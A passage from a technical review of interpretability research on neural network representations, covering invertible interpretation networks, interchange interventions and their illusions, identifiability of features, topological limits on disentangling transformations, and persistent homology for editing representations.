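where s(u) is 1 if u is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Umbrellas then have the coordinates (t, 1) and doors (t, −1). Since s(u)² = 1, the inverse is

x = (u + w·s(u))/2,  y = (u − w·s(u))/2.

Setting u to −1 for every image closes everything:

| Image | (x, y) | (u, w) | After the edit | Back in the original space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open umbrella | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
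| Closed umbrella | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Open door | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Closed door | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

No probe of any kind can now recover which objects were open, and the class is intact. Neither projection in the earlier example achieved both. The simpler formula |x| − |y| gives the same class values for these four images, but using it would make the map non-invertible on the whole plane, since (0, 1) and (−1, 2) would both map to (1, −1).

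### Coupling layers

In practice f is a neural network, and most neural networks aren't invertible. *Coupling layers* are invertible by design. Each one splits its input into two halves, h₁ and h₂, and computes

h₁′ = h₁·s₁(h₂) + m₁(h₂)
h₂′ = h₂·s₂(h₁′) + m₂(h₁′)

The scales s and shifts m can be the outputs of any neural network, provided that no scale is zero. Going backwards, one knows h₁′ and so can recompute s₂ and m₂, which gives

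h₂ = (h₂′ − m₂(h₁′))/s₂(h₁′).

With h₂ known, h₁ follows in the same way, so inverting the layer doesn't require inverting the networks inside it. The map for umbrellas and doors first changes coordinates linearly to (x + y, x − y), then applies half of such a layer, with the scale s(u) and no shift. That scale jumps from −1 to 1, and a continuous network would have to pass through zero to get from one to the other. However, a few continuous layers that only add shifts can produce the same result at the four points.

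### The invertible interpretation network

*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) attached such a map to already trained vision networks without changing them. The map is a stack of coupling layers, fixed shuffles of the coordinates and learned rescaling. It divides f(z) into one group of coordinates, or *factor*, for each concept and a residual factor for everything else.

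They define a concept by pairs of images that share it, such as two animals of the same species. Training pushes the coordinates of f(z) towards independent standard normal distributions, but pushes the shared factor towards a correlation of 0.9 between the two images in a pair. Another term in the loss favours maps that expand volume, which stops the map from shrinking every representation to zero.

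Esser and colleagues first tested the map on autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a vector and decode it again. Replacing one animal face's species factor with another's produced a face with the second animal's species and the first animal's gaze direction. When the map was trained without labels, images decoded along straight lines in f(z) were clean, while those decoded along straight lines in the autoencoder's own space showed ghosting.

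For classifiers, they let one factor drift at random, mapped the result back and computed the network's answer. In a network that recognised coloured digits with about 97% accuracy, the answer hardly changed with the colour factor but did change with the digit factor. A ResNet-50 trained on animal faces was insensitive to greyness, but its answer often changed with the roundness of the contours. The network itself processed these edits, although little more than its final classification layer came after the point where they were made.

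The evidence that the factors separate the concepts consists mostly of example images. The main numerical comparison is of the quality of randomly generated images, and the label-free map did better than five other methods on all four datasets. Esser and colleagues did not compare their map with a learned linear one trained on the same pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the separation required a non-linear map. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) also uses invertible networks, to study which variations in an image leave an existing network's representation unchanged.

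### The non-linear representation dilemma

A few coupling layers can map any four distinct points in the plane to any other four. One layer gives each point its own x-value, and the next can then move each point's y-value separately. These layers could therefore give openness its own coordinate, or just as easily give one to a meaningless label that groups open umbrellas with closed doors. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result of this kind.

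Researchers use interchange interventions to show that a network implements an algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether two comparisons, (x₁ = x₂) and (x₃ = x₄), have the same result. One algorithm computes each comparison and then checks whether the results agree. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher assigns some coordinates of f(z) to the first comparison, replaces their values with those from another input, and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

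Sutter and colleagues prove that, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some invertible f makes this accuracy perfect, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Digital images of a fixed size satisfy this, because there are finitely many of them.
2. Different inputs have different representations at every layer.
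3. At every layer, each possible answer is the network's clear first choice for some representation.
4. The network has enough layers and coordinates to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task on every input.

The proof builds f as a kind of lookup table. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so f can give each input a code in which any one coordinate is enough to identify the input. The coordinate assigned to the first comparison therefore determines that comparison's result, along with everything else about the input.

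Swapping that coordinate from input B into input A gives a mixed code, with one coordinate that identifies B and others that identify A. No real input produces this code, so f⁻¹ can be defined to send it to any unused representation for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. There are always enough of these, because each answer has uncountably many representations and there are only countably many mixed codes. The swap succeeds because the right answer was built into the inverse. Unlike a map made of continuous coupling layers, this one need not be continuous.

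Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. The construction shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training would find one, so they also trained maps.

Their first experiments trained small MLPs on the comparison task, using lists of numbers. With a linear map, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which could suggest that the comparisons were no longer available there. The drop disappeared with a RevNet, a stack of coupling layers that add without scaling. The most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained MLP. But an algorithm that starts by copying x₁ stayed at about 50% with every map, even though further tests suggested that the representation contained x₁. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to the map's limited capacity.

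The other main experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the task, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model must supply the name "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learned this task, but non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these results, because an untrained model violates its fifth assumption.

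None of these experiments used a vision model, although the theorem covers vision models that meet its assumptions. A linear map can miss a feature that the model encodes non-linearly, but a sufficiently flexible map can succeed whether or not the model uses the feature.

### Linear swaps can mislead too

Restricting f to linear maps rules out the lookup table, but a swap along a single direction can still succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that returns its input. The network computes the hidden vector h = (x, 0, x) from a number x and outputs 2h₂ + h₃.

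- The first coordinate is *disconnected*. It varies with the input, but the output ignores it.
- The second is *dormant*. It would affect the output, but it is always zero.
- The third carries the signal.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher swaps in components from an input of 5.

| Component swapped in | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
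| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping along (1, 1, 0) changes the output exactly as swapping the real signal does. The inputs differ in the disconnected coordinate, and the projection spreads that difference equally over the disconnected and dormant coordinates. This makes the dormant coordinate, which is otherwise always zero, nonzero. Swapping the whole plane that contains the direction doesn't change the output, because the dormant coordinate stays at zero.

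Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small, again on the task of supplying the name that isn't repeated. They used Distributed Alignment Search to find a direction that carries the order of the names, once in the hidden units of one MLP layer and once in the token vector to which all layers add their outputs. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

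| Component swapped in | MLP, layer 8 | Token vector after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found | 47% | 141% |
| Only its connected part | 14% | 128% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 14% |

Removing the disconnected part of the direction in the MLP eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly favors the right name. The same removal makes little difference in the token vector, where "disconnected" means only that the part has no effect on three attention heads known to matter for the task. A linear method can therefore find either a direction that the model uses or one that it doesn't.

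MLP layers have many hidden dimensions that make this possible. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a token vector of 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space can't affect anything later. In the Large vision transformer, each has 4,096 units and writes to 1,024 coordinates, which leaves at least 3,072 such dimensions. Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to the token vector are less prone to the problem, because every earlier layer's contribution at that position passes through it. The same should hold for edits to whole patch tokens.

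The illusion also affects attempts to locate stored facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP layers that changed the city the model gave for a landmark, although swapping the whole layer had almost no effect. A known method edits facts by making a small change to one layer's weights, and they show that this is often close to an edit along one such direction. This would explain why the method can succeed in layers that don't store the fact.

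In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The toy network supports the first objection because its arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates to a rotated set with axes (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). The input varies along (1, 1, 0), which affects the output. It also varies along (1, −1, 2), but this axis is disconnected because it has no effect on the output. The third axis, (−1, 1, 1), is dormant because it would affect the output but the input never varies along it. In these coordinates, the supposed illusion (1, 1, 0) is the real signal, and the original third coordinate is a mixture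 of the disconnected and dormant axes, since (1, −1, 2) + (−1, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 3).

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry in the toy network, but they answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden units with the token vector, which are separate parts of the model. Whether a swap is illusory therefore depends partly on how one divides the model into parts. But the measurements for GPT-2 Small don't depend on whether the swap is called illusory. The swap makes layer 8 write a strong signal about name order that it doesn't normally write, so the swap's success is poor evidence that the layer normally carries that signal.

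### Why unlabelled data can't choose the coordinates

Ignoring the model's output and looking for statistically independent coordinates isn't enough to avoid these problems either when the maps are flexible. Mueller and colleagues cite the general result that unlabelled data can't identify the underlying factors without further assumptions (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999; Locatello and colleagues, 2019).

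For example, let a and b be independent features, each with a standard normal distribution, and let z = (a, b). Consider a map that rotates each point about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance from the origin. It takes (1, 0) to (0.54, 0.84) and (2, 0) to (−0.83, 1.82). The probability density of z depends only on distance from the origin, and the map preserves both this distance and area, so the new coordinates are also independent and standard normal. The data alone therefore can't distinguish a and b from the new coordinates as the true features, even though changing one new coordinate generally changes both a and b.

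The label-free loss of Esser and colleagues has the same value for both sets of coordinates, so their clean straight-line paths don't show that the individual axes are meaningful. Their paired images add the missing assumption, which is that the two images in a pair share a factor. A swirl that mixes this factor with the residual lowers the correlation between the images and raises the loss. A swirl within one factor can remain, but it is harmless if one always swaps the whole factor.

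When the map is linear, the factors' independence is enough to identify them up to order and scale, as long as at most one is normally distributed. A restriction on the map can therefore replace labels, provided the restriction holds for the model.

### What makes a success informative

Sutter and colleagues trained their maps, and Makelov and colleagues their directions, to find edits that produce the desired output, which makes that output weaker evidence. Esser and colleagues trained their map only on representations, without using the classifier's answers. Their finding that the digit classifier ignored the colour factor is more informative because the map was not trained to produce that result. However, an edit could still produce a vector unlike any that the network normally computes.

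Where training does use the output, the map can be tested on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that weren't in the training sentences, accuracy was low. The map had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. A stricter test would also hold out kinds of swap, for example by training a map to close umbrellas and testing it on doors. But Makelov and colleagues tested with new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the misleading direction still worked. New inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its training examples, but they can't reveal a dormant pathway that works for every input.

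An untrained network is a useful baseline for both problems. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original, so the search's success didn't depend on anything the layer had learned. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even when the weights were still random. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model improved and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, so only the linear result distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one.

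Random layers preserve much of the information in their input, and a powerful non-linear map can build the variable from that information. In the trained model, the same map may be building the variable in this way, or it may be finding one that is really there. The baseline doesn't rule out the second possibility, and the map's accuracy isn't enough to distinguish the two.

Researchers can also vary the map's capacity. In the same Pythia model, maps with one or two non-linear layers reached perfect accuracy only later in the model's training, so the amount of non-linearity needed fell as the model learned. A curve of accuracy against capacity, for trained and untrained networks, is more informative than the accuracy of one large map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled point at which to stop adding capacity, and note that the similar debate about probes never settled the question.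 Linear maps are also suspect, since theirs sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

Limiting the map's capacity does not help with the dormant pathway, because a single direction is already the simplest possible map. The useful checks are removing the disconnected part of the direction, swapping the whole component, and measuring how much the remaining part varies on ordinary inputs.

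Finally, an edit should change the concept it targets and leave others unchanged. Across the language models and sparse autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues steered, the average ratio of a feature's intended effect to its combined side effects ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. They also divided a concept's response to its own feature by its combined response to the other concepts' features, and this ratio averaged between 0.23 and 0.76.

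Each ratio combines the effects on seven to nine other concept values, so the average side effect is smaller than the ratio suggests. For the first ratio, 0.84 means an average side effect of 13–17% of the intended effect, while 0.25 means 44–57%. Still, measures that only correlate features with labels had rated most of the same features as specific to one concept. Giving each concept its own coordinates, as an invertible map does, therefore doesn't guarantee that edits to those coordinates have separate effects. For example, Esser and colleagues moved four faces in a straight line through f(z), along the average difference between faces with and without beards, and in their images the apparent gender of three of the faces changed too.

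## Topological limits on giving each factor its own subspace

The invertible map for umbrellas and doors gave openness its own coordinate. For some other features, no continuous map can do this, however many layers it has. The obstacle comes from topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a set is in one piece. In *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) proved a general result of this kind for images. It concerns a *finite group* of transformations, a finite set of changes that one can combine and undo, such as rotations by multiples of 36 degrees.

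Suppose an encoder splits its representation of an image into two parts. The *pose part* depends only on which transformed version of the image the encoder receives. The *content part* is the same for all versions of one image and differs between images that aren't versions of each other. The theorem is that no continuous encoder can do this for all images of a given size.

### Three pixels are enough

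Consider three-pixel images (a, b, c) and a shift that moves each value one place to the right and the last value to the front. The image (1, 0, 0) has three versions: itself, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The pose part needs three different values to tell them apart. It may not contain information about which image was shifted, so every other image must use the same three values. But the uniform image (1, 1, 1) has only one version, and an encoder can't give one image three values. So no encoder of any kind meets the definition for every image.

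Exempting uniform images doesn't remove the discontinuity. The image (1, 0, 0) can be changed gradually into (0, 1, 0) by raising the second pixel to 1 and then lowering the first to 0, and no image along the way is uniform. The pose part has different values at the two ends and only three possible values, so it must jump somewhere along the path.

The general proof uses the same idea. The space of all images is connected, so a continuous function can't map it onto several separate points. Bouchacourt and colleagues also assume that the encoder has a continuous inverse, but this step only requires the pose part to be continuous. The step also doesn't depend on the size of the representation, so adding dimensions wouldn't help.

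### Nearly symmetric images

The jumps are unavoidable around every image that has a symmetry. For example, rotating an equilateral triangle by 120 degrees gives the same image. If one corner has a faint dot, the rotation moves the dot to another corner, and the pose part must assign the two images values that are a fixed distance apart. As the dot fades, the images become almost identical, but their pose values stay just as far apart.

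The three-pixel images (1.01, 1, 1) and (1, 1.01, 1) are 0.014 apart. If their pose values are 1 apart, the encoder must magnify the difference about 71 times. Reducing the extra brightness from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the required magnification to about 707 times.

The content part has no such difficulty. Consider the four numbers

a + b + c,  ab + bc + ca,  abc,  (a − b)(b − c)(c − a).

Two three-pixel images agree on all four polynomials exactly when one is a shifted version of the other. The polynomials therefore erase position smoothly and keep everything else, even though no continuous encoder has a separate position value to set or swap. They are a counterexample to the claim by Bouchacourt and colleagues, in an appendix, that the content part can't be differentiable at symmetric images. Bouchacourt and colleagues show that certain small changes to a symmetric image have the same first-order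 effect, but overlook that second-order effects can still distinguish them.

### Digits and random shapes

Bouchacourt and colleagues first trained three kinds of variational autoencoder without labels. When the training images showed only a handwritten 4 in ten orientations, changing one latent number mostly rotated the digit. With all ten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, no single latent number did this, and rotating a digit moved its representation in many directions instead of within a small subspace.

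This failure could also have come from the lack of labels, since unlabelled data can't identify features without further assumptions. A second experiment therefore gave the network pairs of images and the true angle between them. The network had to represent each rotation by rotating two latent coordinates and leaving the others unchanged. It rotated some digits correctly and failed on others. On 2,000 shapes, each made by joining five random points with straight lines, it often replaced the shape with a different, stereotyped one.

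These failures suggest that the separation is hard to learn, but they don't follow directly from the theorem. A flexible enough continuous map can assign any codes to a finite set of images, and random shapes rarely have an exact rotational symmetry. Bouchacourt and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network, trained for longer on more examples, might succeed, and that the theorem doesn't establish how hard approximate separation is.

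### Operators on the whole representation

Their remedy is to give each transformation an operator that may change every coordinate. The encoder then has to be *equivariant*: encoding a shifted image must give the same result as encoding the original and applying the operator. For three pixels, with images written as rows, the *shift operator* is the matrix

S = [ 0 1 0 ; 0 0 1 ; 1 0 0 ],

and (a, b, c)S = (c, a, b). Applying it three times returns the original image. It leaves a uniform image unchanged, which is correct, and nothing requires three codes for that image. If the encoder multiplies the image x by an invertible matrix W, the operator on the representation xW becomes W⁻¹SW.

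For larger images, the operator repeats such a block down its diagonal. Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that a suitable linear encoder exists for transformations that cycle through a fixed number of steps and leave no pixel in place. Shifts with wrap-around meet these conditions, and image rotations nearly do, since they leave only the centre in place.

The operator is linear, and the same matrix works for every image, so the theorem doesn't rule out linear edits of position. It rules out a subspace that holds position and nothing else. In three dimensions, S leaves the direction (1, 1, 1) alone and turns the plane at right angles to it by 120 degrees. That plane contains everything about position, but also nearly everything about shape:

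| Edit to (6, 0, 0) | Result |
|---|---|
| Apply S | (0, 6, 0), the same shape one place along |
| Remove the plane | (2, 2, 2), only the average brightness |
| Swap in the plane component of (0, 3, 3) | (0, 3, 3), the other image entirely |

Steering with a fixed vector fails as well, for the same reason as on the circle of hues.

The shift operator acts on more dimensions as the number of steps in the cycle grows. On a ring of ten pixels, a one-place shift leaves one direction unchanged, reverses another, and rotates four planes by 36, 72, 108 and 144 degrees, so rotating a single plane can't reproduce it. The curve-orientation block in InceptionV1 had a similar structure, with waves of one, two and three cycles per turn. For ten rotations and an 800-dimensional representation, the shift operator leaves 80 dimensions unchanged and acts on the other 720.

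The table gives the mean squared error of predicted images on test data, for ten rotations or ten horizontal shifts.

| Images | Operator on two coordinates | Shift operator |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, rotated | 0.0208 | 0.0002 |
| Shapes, shifted | 0.0352 | 0.0052 |
| Digits, rotated | 0.0660 | 0.0004 |
| Digits, shifted | 0.0838 | 0.0079 |

These figures appear to come from linear encoders. The algebra of the ten-pixel ring is enough to explain why two coordinates are too few for a linear encoder, so the gap in the table is weak evidence of how a strong non-linear encoder would compare.

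Distributed operators can also handle transformations whose order matters. If rotation changed only one set of coordinates and translation only another, doing them in either order would give the same result. But moving a point one step right from the centre of the picture and then rotating by 90 degrees puts it above the centre, while rotating first and then moving leaves it on the right. Rotation and translation therefore can't have separate subspaces, even if no image is symmetric. Bouchacourt and colleagues handled both by applying one operator after another with a learned linear layer between them. With four rotations and 25 translations, the test error was 0.0049 on shapes and 0.004 on digits.

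Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, later used operators to recognise digits in unfamiliar orientations. They trained a linear encoder and a small classifier on digits rotated by at most 72 degrees, against random checkerboard backgrounds. At test time, they applied each possible rotation to the representation, kept the one that brought the digit closest to stored upright examples, and passed the result to the classifier.

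| Method | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, upside down |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 77.3% | 25.6% |
| Fixed operator, angle inferred | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| Learned operator, angle inferred | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| Fixed operator, angle supplied | 95.9% | 95.8% |

Training included no upside-down digits, but repeating a small rotation in the representation was enough to reach one. The learned operator did less well on horizontal shifts. When the shift was inferred, accuracy fell from 92% at no shift to 72% at the largest.

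### Circles, doughnuts and 3D rotations

A feature can also fail to fit because its subspace has too few dimensions. Hue, for example, is circular, and no continuous map from a circle to a line is one-to-one. If f(θ) is the number such a map assigns to hue θ, then f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) changes sign when θ advances by 180 degrees. The difference must therefore be zero for some θ, so that hue and its opposite share a number.

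In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder with one latent number on 1,000 evenly spaced points of a circle. The autoencoder reconstructed most points well but broke the circle at an arbitrary point, where the error was about 1,000 times its typical size. If the training data were sparse in one region, the break moved there. Adding a second latent number removed the problem.

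Even when the latent space has enough dimensions for a good encoding, training may not find it. Two independent cyclic features, such as hue and orientation, together form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, which fits in three dimensions. When Batson and colleagues trained an autoencoder with three latent dimensions on a torus in four-dimensional space, most training runs pinched one of the circles in two places. The set of all rotations of a solid object fits in five dimensions but not in four, yet the error with five latent dimensions was about as large as with three.

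Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2018), in *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding*, designed a network whose latent space has the same topology as the data. A *homeomorphic* encoder maps the data onto the latent space continuously and one-to-one, with a continuous inverse. They compared six autoencoders on synthetic vectors generated from 3D rotations. The only one with a continuous encoder described each rotation by two points on a sphere, which can represent all rotations continuously. Its reconstruction error was 0.01, compared with 0.27–14.7 for the others.

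On images of a rotating coloured cube, a flat 10-dimensional latent space learned disconnected patches of the rotations, although ten dimensions are more than enough. The two-point form modelled these images best, but only with a decoder designed to apply the rotation. With an ordinary decoder, two of the forms that can't be continuous did better, so matching the topology was not sufficient.

Training can get stuck even when the latent space has the right shape. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trained encoders to map images of a rotating object onto a circle. The network first outputs a point in the plane, then divides it by its distance from the origin to put it on the circle. The points in the plane often traced a figure eight, roughly (cos θ sin θ, sin θ) for an object at angle θ.

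As the object turns from 0 to 180 degrees, the code on the circle moves from 45 to 135 degrees. It then jumps to −45 degrees and moves backwards to −135. Nearly every orientation still has its own code, so reconstruction is good. But to repair the encoding, training would have to reverse one of the arcs, which would temporarily give different orientations the same code and raise the error. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that training in infinitely small steps can't make this repair while the encoder stays one-to-one. Real training takes larger steps and sometimes succeeds.

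Their solution lets the network predict a distribution with several peaks and uses the highest peak as the code. A small change in the weights can then move the code from one peak to another without passing through the bad encodings in between. The table shows how many of 15 training runs ended with a homeomorphic encoder.

| Training method | L-shaped block | Teapot | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
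| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| The same, with four times the pressure to spread codes round the circle | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| Several peaks, with the same extra pressure | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| Ordinary, with true angles supplied | 15 | 13 | 0 |

The aeroplane result is surprising, because the encoder failed in all 15 runs even when the researchers supplied the angle.

### Linked circles and a fourth dimension

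The invertible maps of the previous section have another limit, which depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose a three-dimensional representation places one class of images on the circle A, with points (cos θ, sin θ, 0), and another class on the circle B, with points (1 + cos φ, 0, sin φ). B passes through the centre of A, so the circles are linked like two rings of a chain. No plane separates them, so a linear probe can't classify every image correctly.

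No invertible map of three-dimensional space that is continuous in both directions can put the two linked circles, A and B, on opposite sides of a plane. If one did, we could shrink the image of A to a point on its own side without touching the image of B. Applying the inverse map to every stage would then shrink A itself to a point without touching B. This is impossible because A winds once around B, a single point winds around B zero times, and the number of windings is a whole number that can't change unless the curves touch.

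Adding a fourth coordinate w, initially zero, removes the obstacle. Let d_A and d_B be the distances from (x, y, z) to the two circles, and add d_B/(d_A + d_B) to w. This sets w = 1 on A and leaves w = 0 on B. The map is a coupling layer, so it is invertible. A linear probe can now recover the class from w. Adding 5w to x then moves A away from B, and another coupling layer can return w to zero, leaving two unlinked circles in the original three dimensions.

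In D dimensions, two smooth closed sets can be linked in this way only if their own dimensions add up to at least D − 1. For two circles the sum is 2, so D can be at most 3. In a backbone with 1,024 dimensions the sum must be at least 1,023, so linking is no obstacle for low-dimensional features such as hue or object orientation. Linking could matter again for a map restricted to a three-dimensional subspace of the backbone.

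### How much of this applies to real backbones

A thousand-dimensional space has ample room for a circle or for the set of all 3D rotations, so dimensions run short only when the researcher chooses a method that uses too few. KANSteer, for example, assigns each representation a single coordinate. Such a method would have to cut a full circle of hues somewhere, giving nearly identical hues on either side of the cut very different coordinates.

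The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it does depend on a strict definition and on the range of images. For rotations by any angle, one can define pose as the direction from the centre of the picture to its centre of brightness. This direction turns with the image. Rotating each image back until the direction points upwards gives the content part. Both parts are continuous as long as the two centres don't coincide, so a set of images that keeps well away from that case allows a continuous separation. (The finite-group proof doesn't apply, because pose can now take any value on a circle.)

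Even near a symmetric image, a mistake about pose may matter little. Confusing two orientations of the dotted triangle makes the angle wrong by 120 degrees but only misplaces a faint dot in the picture. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the purpose requires an accurate picture or an accurate angle.

Whole photographs are rarely exactly symmetric, but many single patches show only plain wall or clear sky, so they have no edge and no edge orientation. A continuous encoder can handle such patches by shrinking the circle of orientations to a point as contrast fades. The plane containing the circle then also encodes contrast, so removing the plane would remove both orientation and contrast, as removing the plane in the three-pixel example removed both shape and position.

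A pretrained encoder also may not preserve the information that the definition requires. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) trained a small MLP to predict the rotation angle from the features of an image and its rotated copy. The MLP explained only 24% of the variance with iBOT's features, but 94% with features from a network also trained to reconstruct transformed images. If an encoder has largely discarded rotation, its features contain little rotation information to separate, and no operator on them could reliably produce the features of the rotated image.

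The architecture of a standard vision transformer does not provide such an operator either. *Eq.Bot* (2026) explains that most rotations mix content across patch boundaries. Even a 90-degree rotation, which maps the grid of patches onto itself, also rotates the pixels inside each patch, while the position vectors stay at their original grid locations. A single matrix can represent this rotation at the input only if the learned patch projection and position vectors happen to satisfy matching conditions.

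Networks can be trained directly for equivariance. *EquiCaps* (2025) does this for rotations of 3D objects, and multiplying an object's pose embedding by a rotation matrix moved the embedding close to those of the correspondingly rotated object. There is less evidence on harder problems. Dinh and Deny write that researchers have not yet shown that latent operators scale to large, complex datasets outside the range of training, and that it is unclear which layer should contain them.

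One could test the idea on a frozen backbone such as DINOv2 by rotating images by 90 degrees, moving the original patch tokens to their rotated positions, and fitting one matrix that maps them to the rotated images' tokens. One could then check whether the matrix also works on object categories left out of the fit, and how much accuracy it loses when it can change only a small subspace.

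## Persistent homology as a tool for editing representations

A model represents a set of images as separate points, which have no loops or holes. To study their topology, researchers first join nearby points into a shape, which depends on how close two points must be to count as nearby. *Persistent homology* records the distances at which each component, loop or hole appears and disappears as this threshold varies over all distances. Researchers can also adjust the representations until this record takes a chosen form.

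### Four points on a square

The *Vietoris–Rips complex* is built from a set of points, such as the corners of a square with sides of length 1, as a scale grows from zero. An edge joins two points once their distance is at most the scale, and a triangle is filled in once all three of its edges are present.

| Scale | What happens | Births and deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four separate points | Four components are born |
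| 1 | The four sides appear | Three components die and a loop is born |
| 1.41 | The diagonals appear and triangles fill the square | The loop dies |

The last component never dies. The loop's *persistence*, its death minus its birth, is 0.41. A *persistence diagram* plots each feature as the point (birth, death), so short-lived features lie near the diagonal, where birth equals death. The survey *Persistence-based topological optimization* (Carrière, Ike and colleagues, 2026) halves all distances, which would put this loop at (0.5, 0.71).

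More points make a loop easier to recognise. Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 give a loop that is born at 0.52 and dies at 1.73.

### Differentiating through a diagram

Every birth or death above zero equals the distance between two particular points, so one can differentiate it with respect to their positions. Suppose the corners are A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (1, 1) and D = (0, 1.1). The longest side, DA, completes the loop at 1.1, and the shorter diagonal, AC, fills it at 1.41. The gradient of the persistence is

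A: (−0.71, 0.29), B: (0, 0), C: (0.71, 0.71), D: (0, −1).

Moving each point by 0.05 times its gradient lengthens AC, shortens DA and raises the persistence from 0.31 to 0.41. B does not move, although it is a corner of the loop. After the step, BD is the shorter diagonal, so the next step must lengthen BD instead of AC. The gradient jumps whenever a different pair of points starts to determine a birth or death.

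*Optimizing persistent homology based functions* (Carrière, Chazal and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for gradients of such functions and a condition under which gradient descent with random noise converges to a critical point, though that point may not be a good solution.

A loss can then target a chosen topology. *Hodge Spectral Surrogates for Topology-Constrained Optimization* (2026) gives two simple examples. Minimising the sum of (death − birth)² over unwanted features reduces their persistence, while minimising the sum of (death − birth − τ)² over wanted features keeps each one's persistence near a target τ. A loss can also penalise the distance between the whole diagram and a target diagram, using the matching of their points that makes this distance smallest.

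Each feature depends on at most four points, so most points in a large set receive no gradient, and descent is slow and erratic. As Carrière and colleagues explain in their survey, one remedy is to average gradients over many small samples. Another is to extend the few non-zero gradients to a smooth field over the whole space. The second remedy suits editing better, because the same field can move the representations of images outside the sample.

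### Noise, distance and cost

Small errors in the points cause only small errors in the persistence diagram. If no point moves by more than ε, no pairwise distance changes by more than 2ε, and births and deaths also shift by at most 2ε, by a stability theorem. Only features with a persistence of at most 4ε can appear or vanish.

The theorem doesn't cover extra points. Adding one point at the centre of the square removes the loop, because the centre is already joined to every corner when the sides appear, and each side immediately completes a filled triangle. A single unusual image could therefore hide a loop in a set of representations.

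The diagram also depends on how one measures distance. Doubling the horizontal coordinate turns the square into a 2 × 1 rectangle, whose loop is born at 2 and dies at 2.24, so the loop's persistence falls from 0.41 to 0.24 even though the shape is larger. A linear probe could compensate by halving one weight. A researcher who rescales the coordinates, or keeps only the directions with the most variance, may therefore find different loops in representations that hold the same linearly readable information.

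Computing loops requires triangles, whose number grows with the cube of the number of points. The 197 tokens that a vision transformer computes for one image form about 1.25 million triangles, and the patch tokens of 1,000 images would form about 10¹⁵. In the worst case, the standard algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the total number of edges, triangles and other pieces, so in practice researchers must work with samples.

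### Topological Concept Representations

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, apply persistence to a small graph of concepts instead of to the representations themselves. They call the resulting diagram a *Topological Concept Representation* (TCR). They build it in four steps:

1. Give each concept i a score mᵢ, the loss of the best constant guess minus the loss of a fitted linear probe. A score of zero means that the probe is no better than guessing.
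2. Measure *interference* by erasing concept i with LEACE, training a new probe for concept j, and computing 1 − (new score of j)/(old score of j). Average the results for the two directions to get ρ, a number from 0 to 1.
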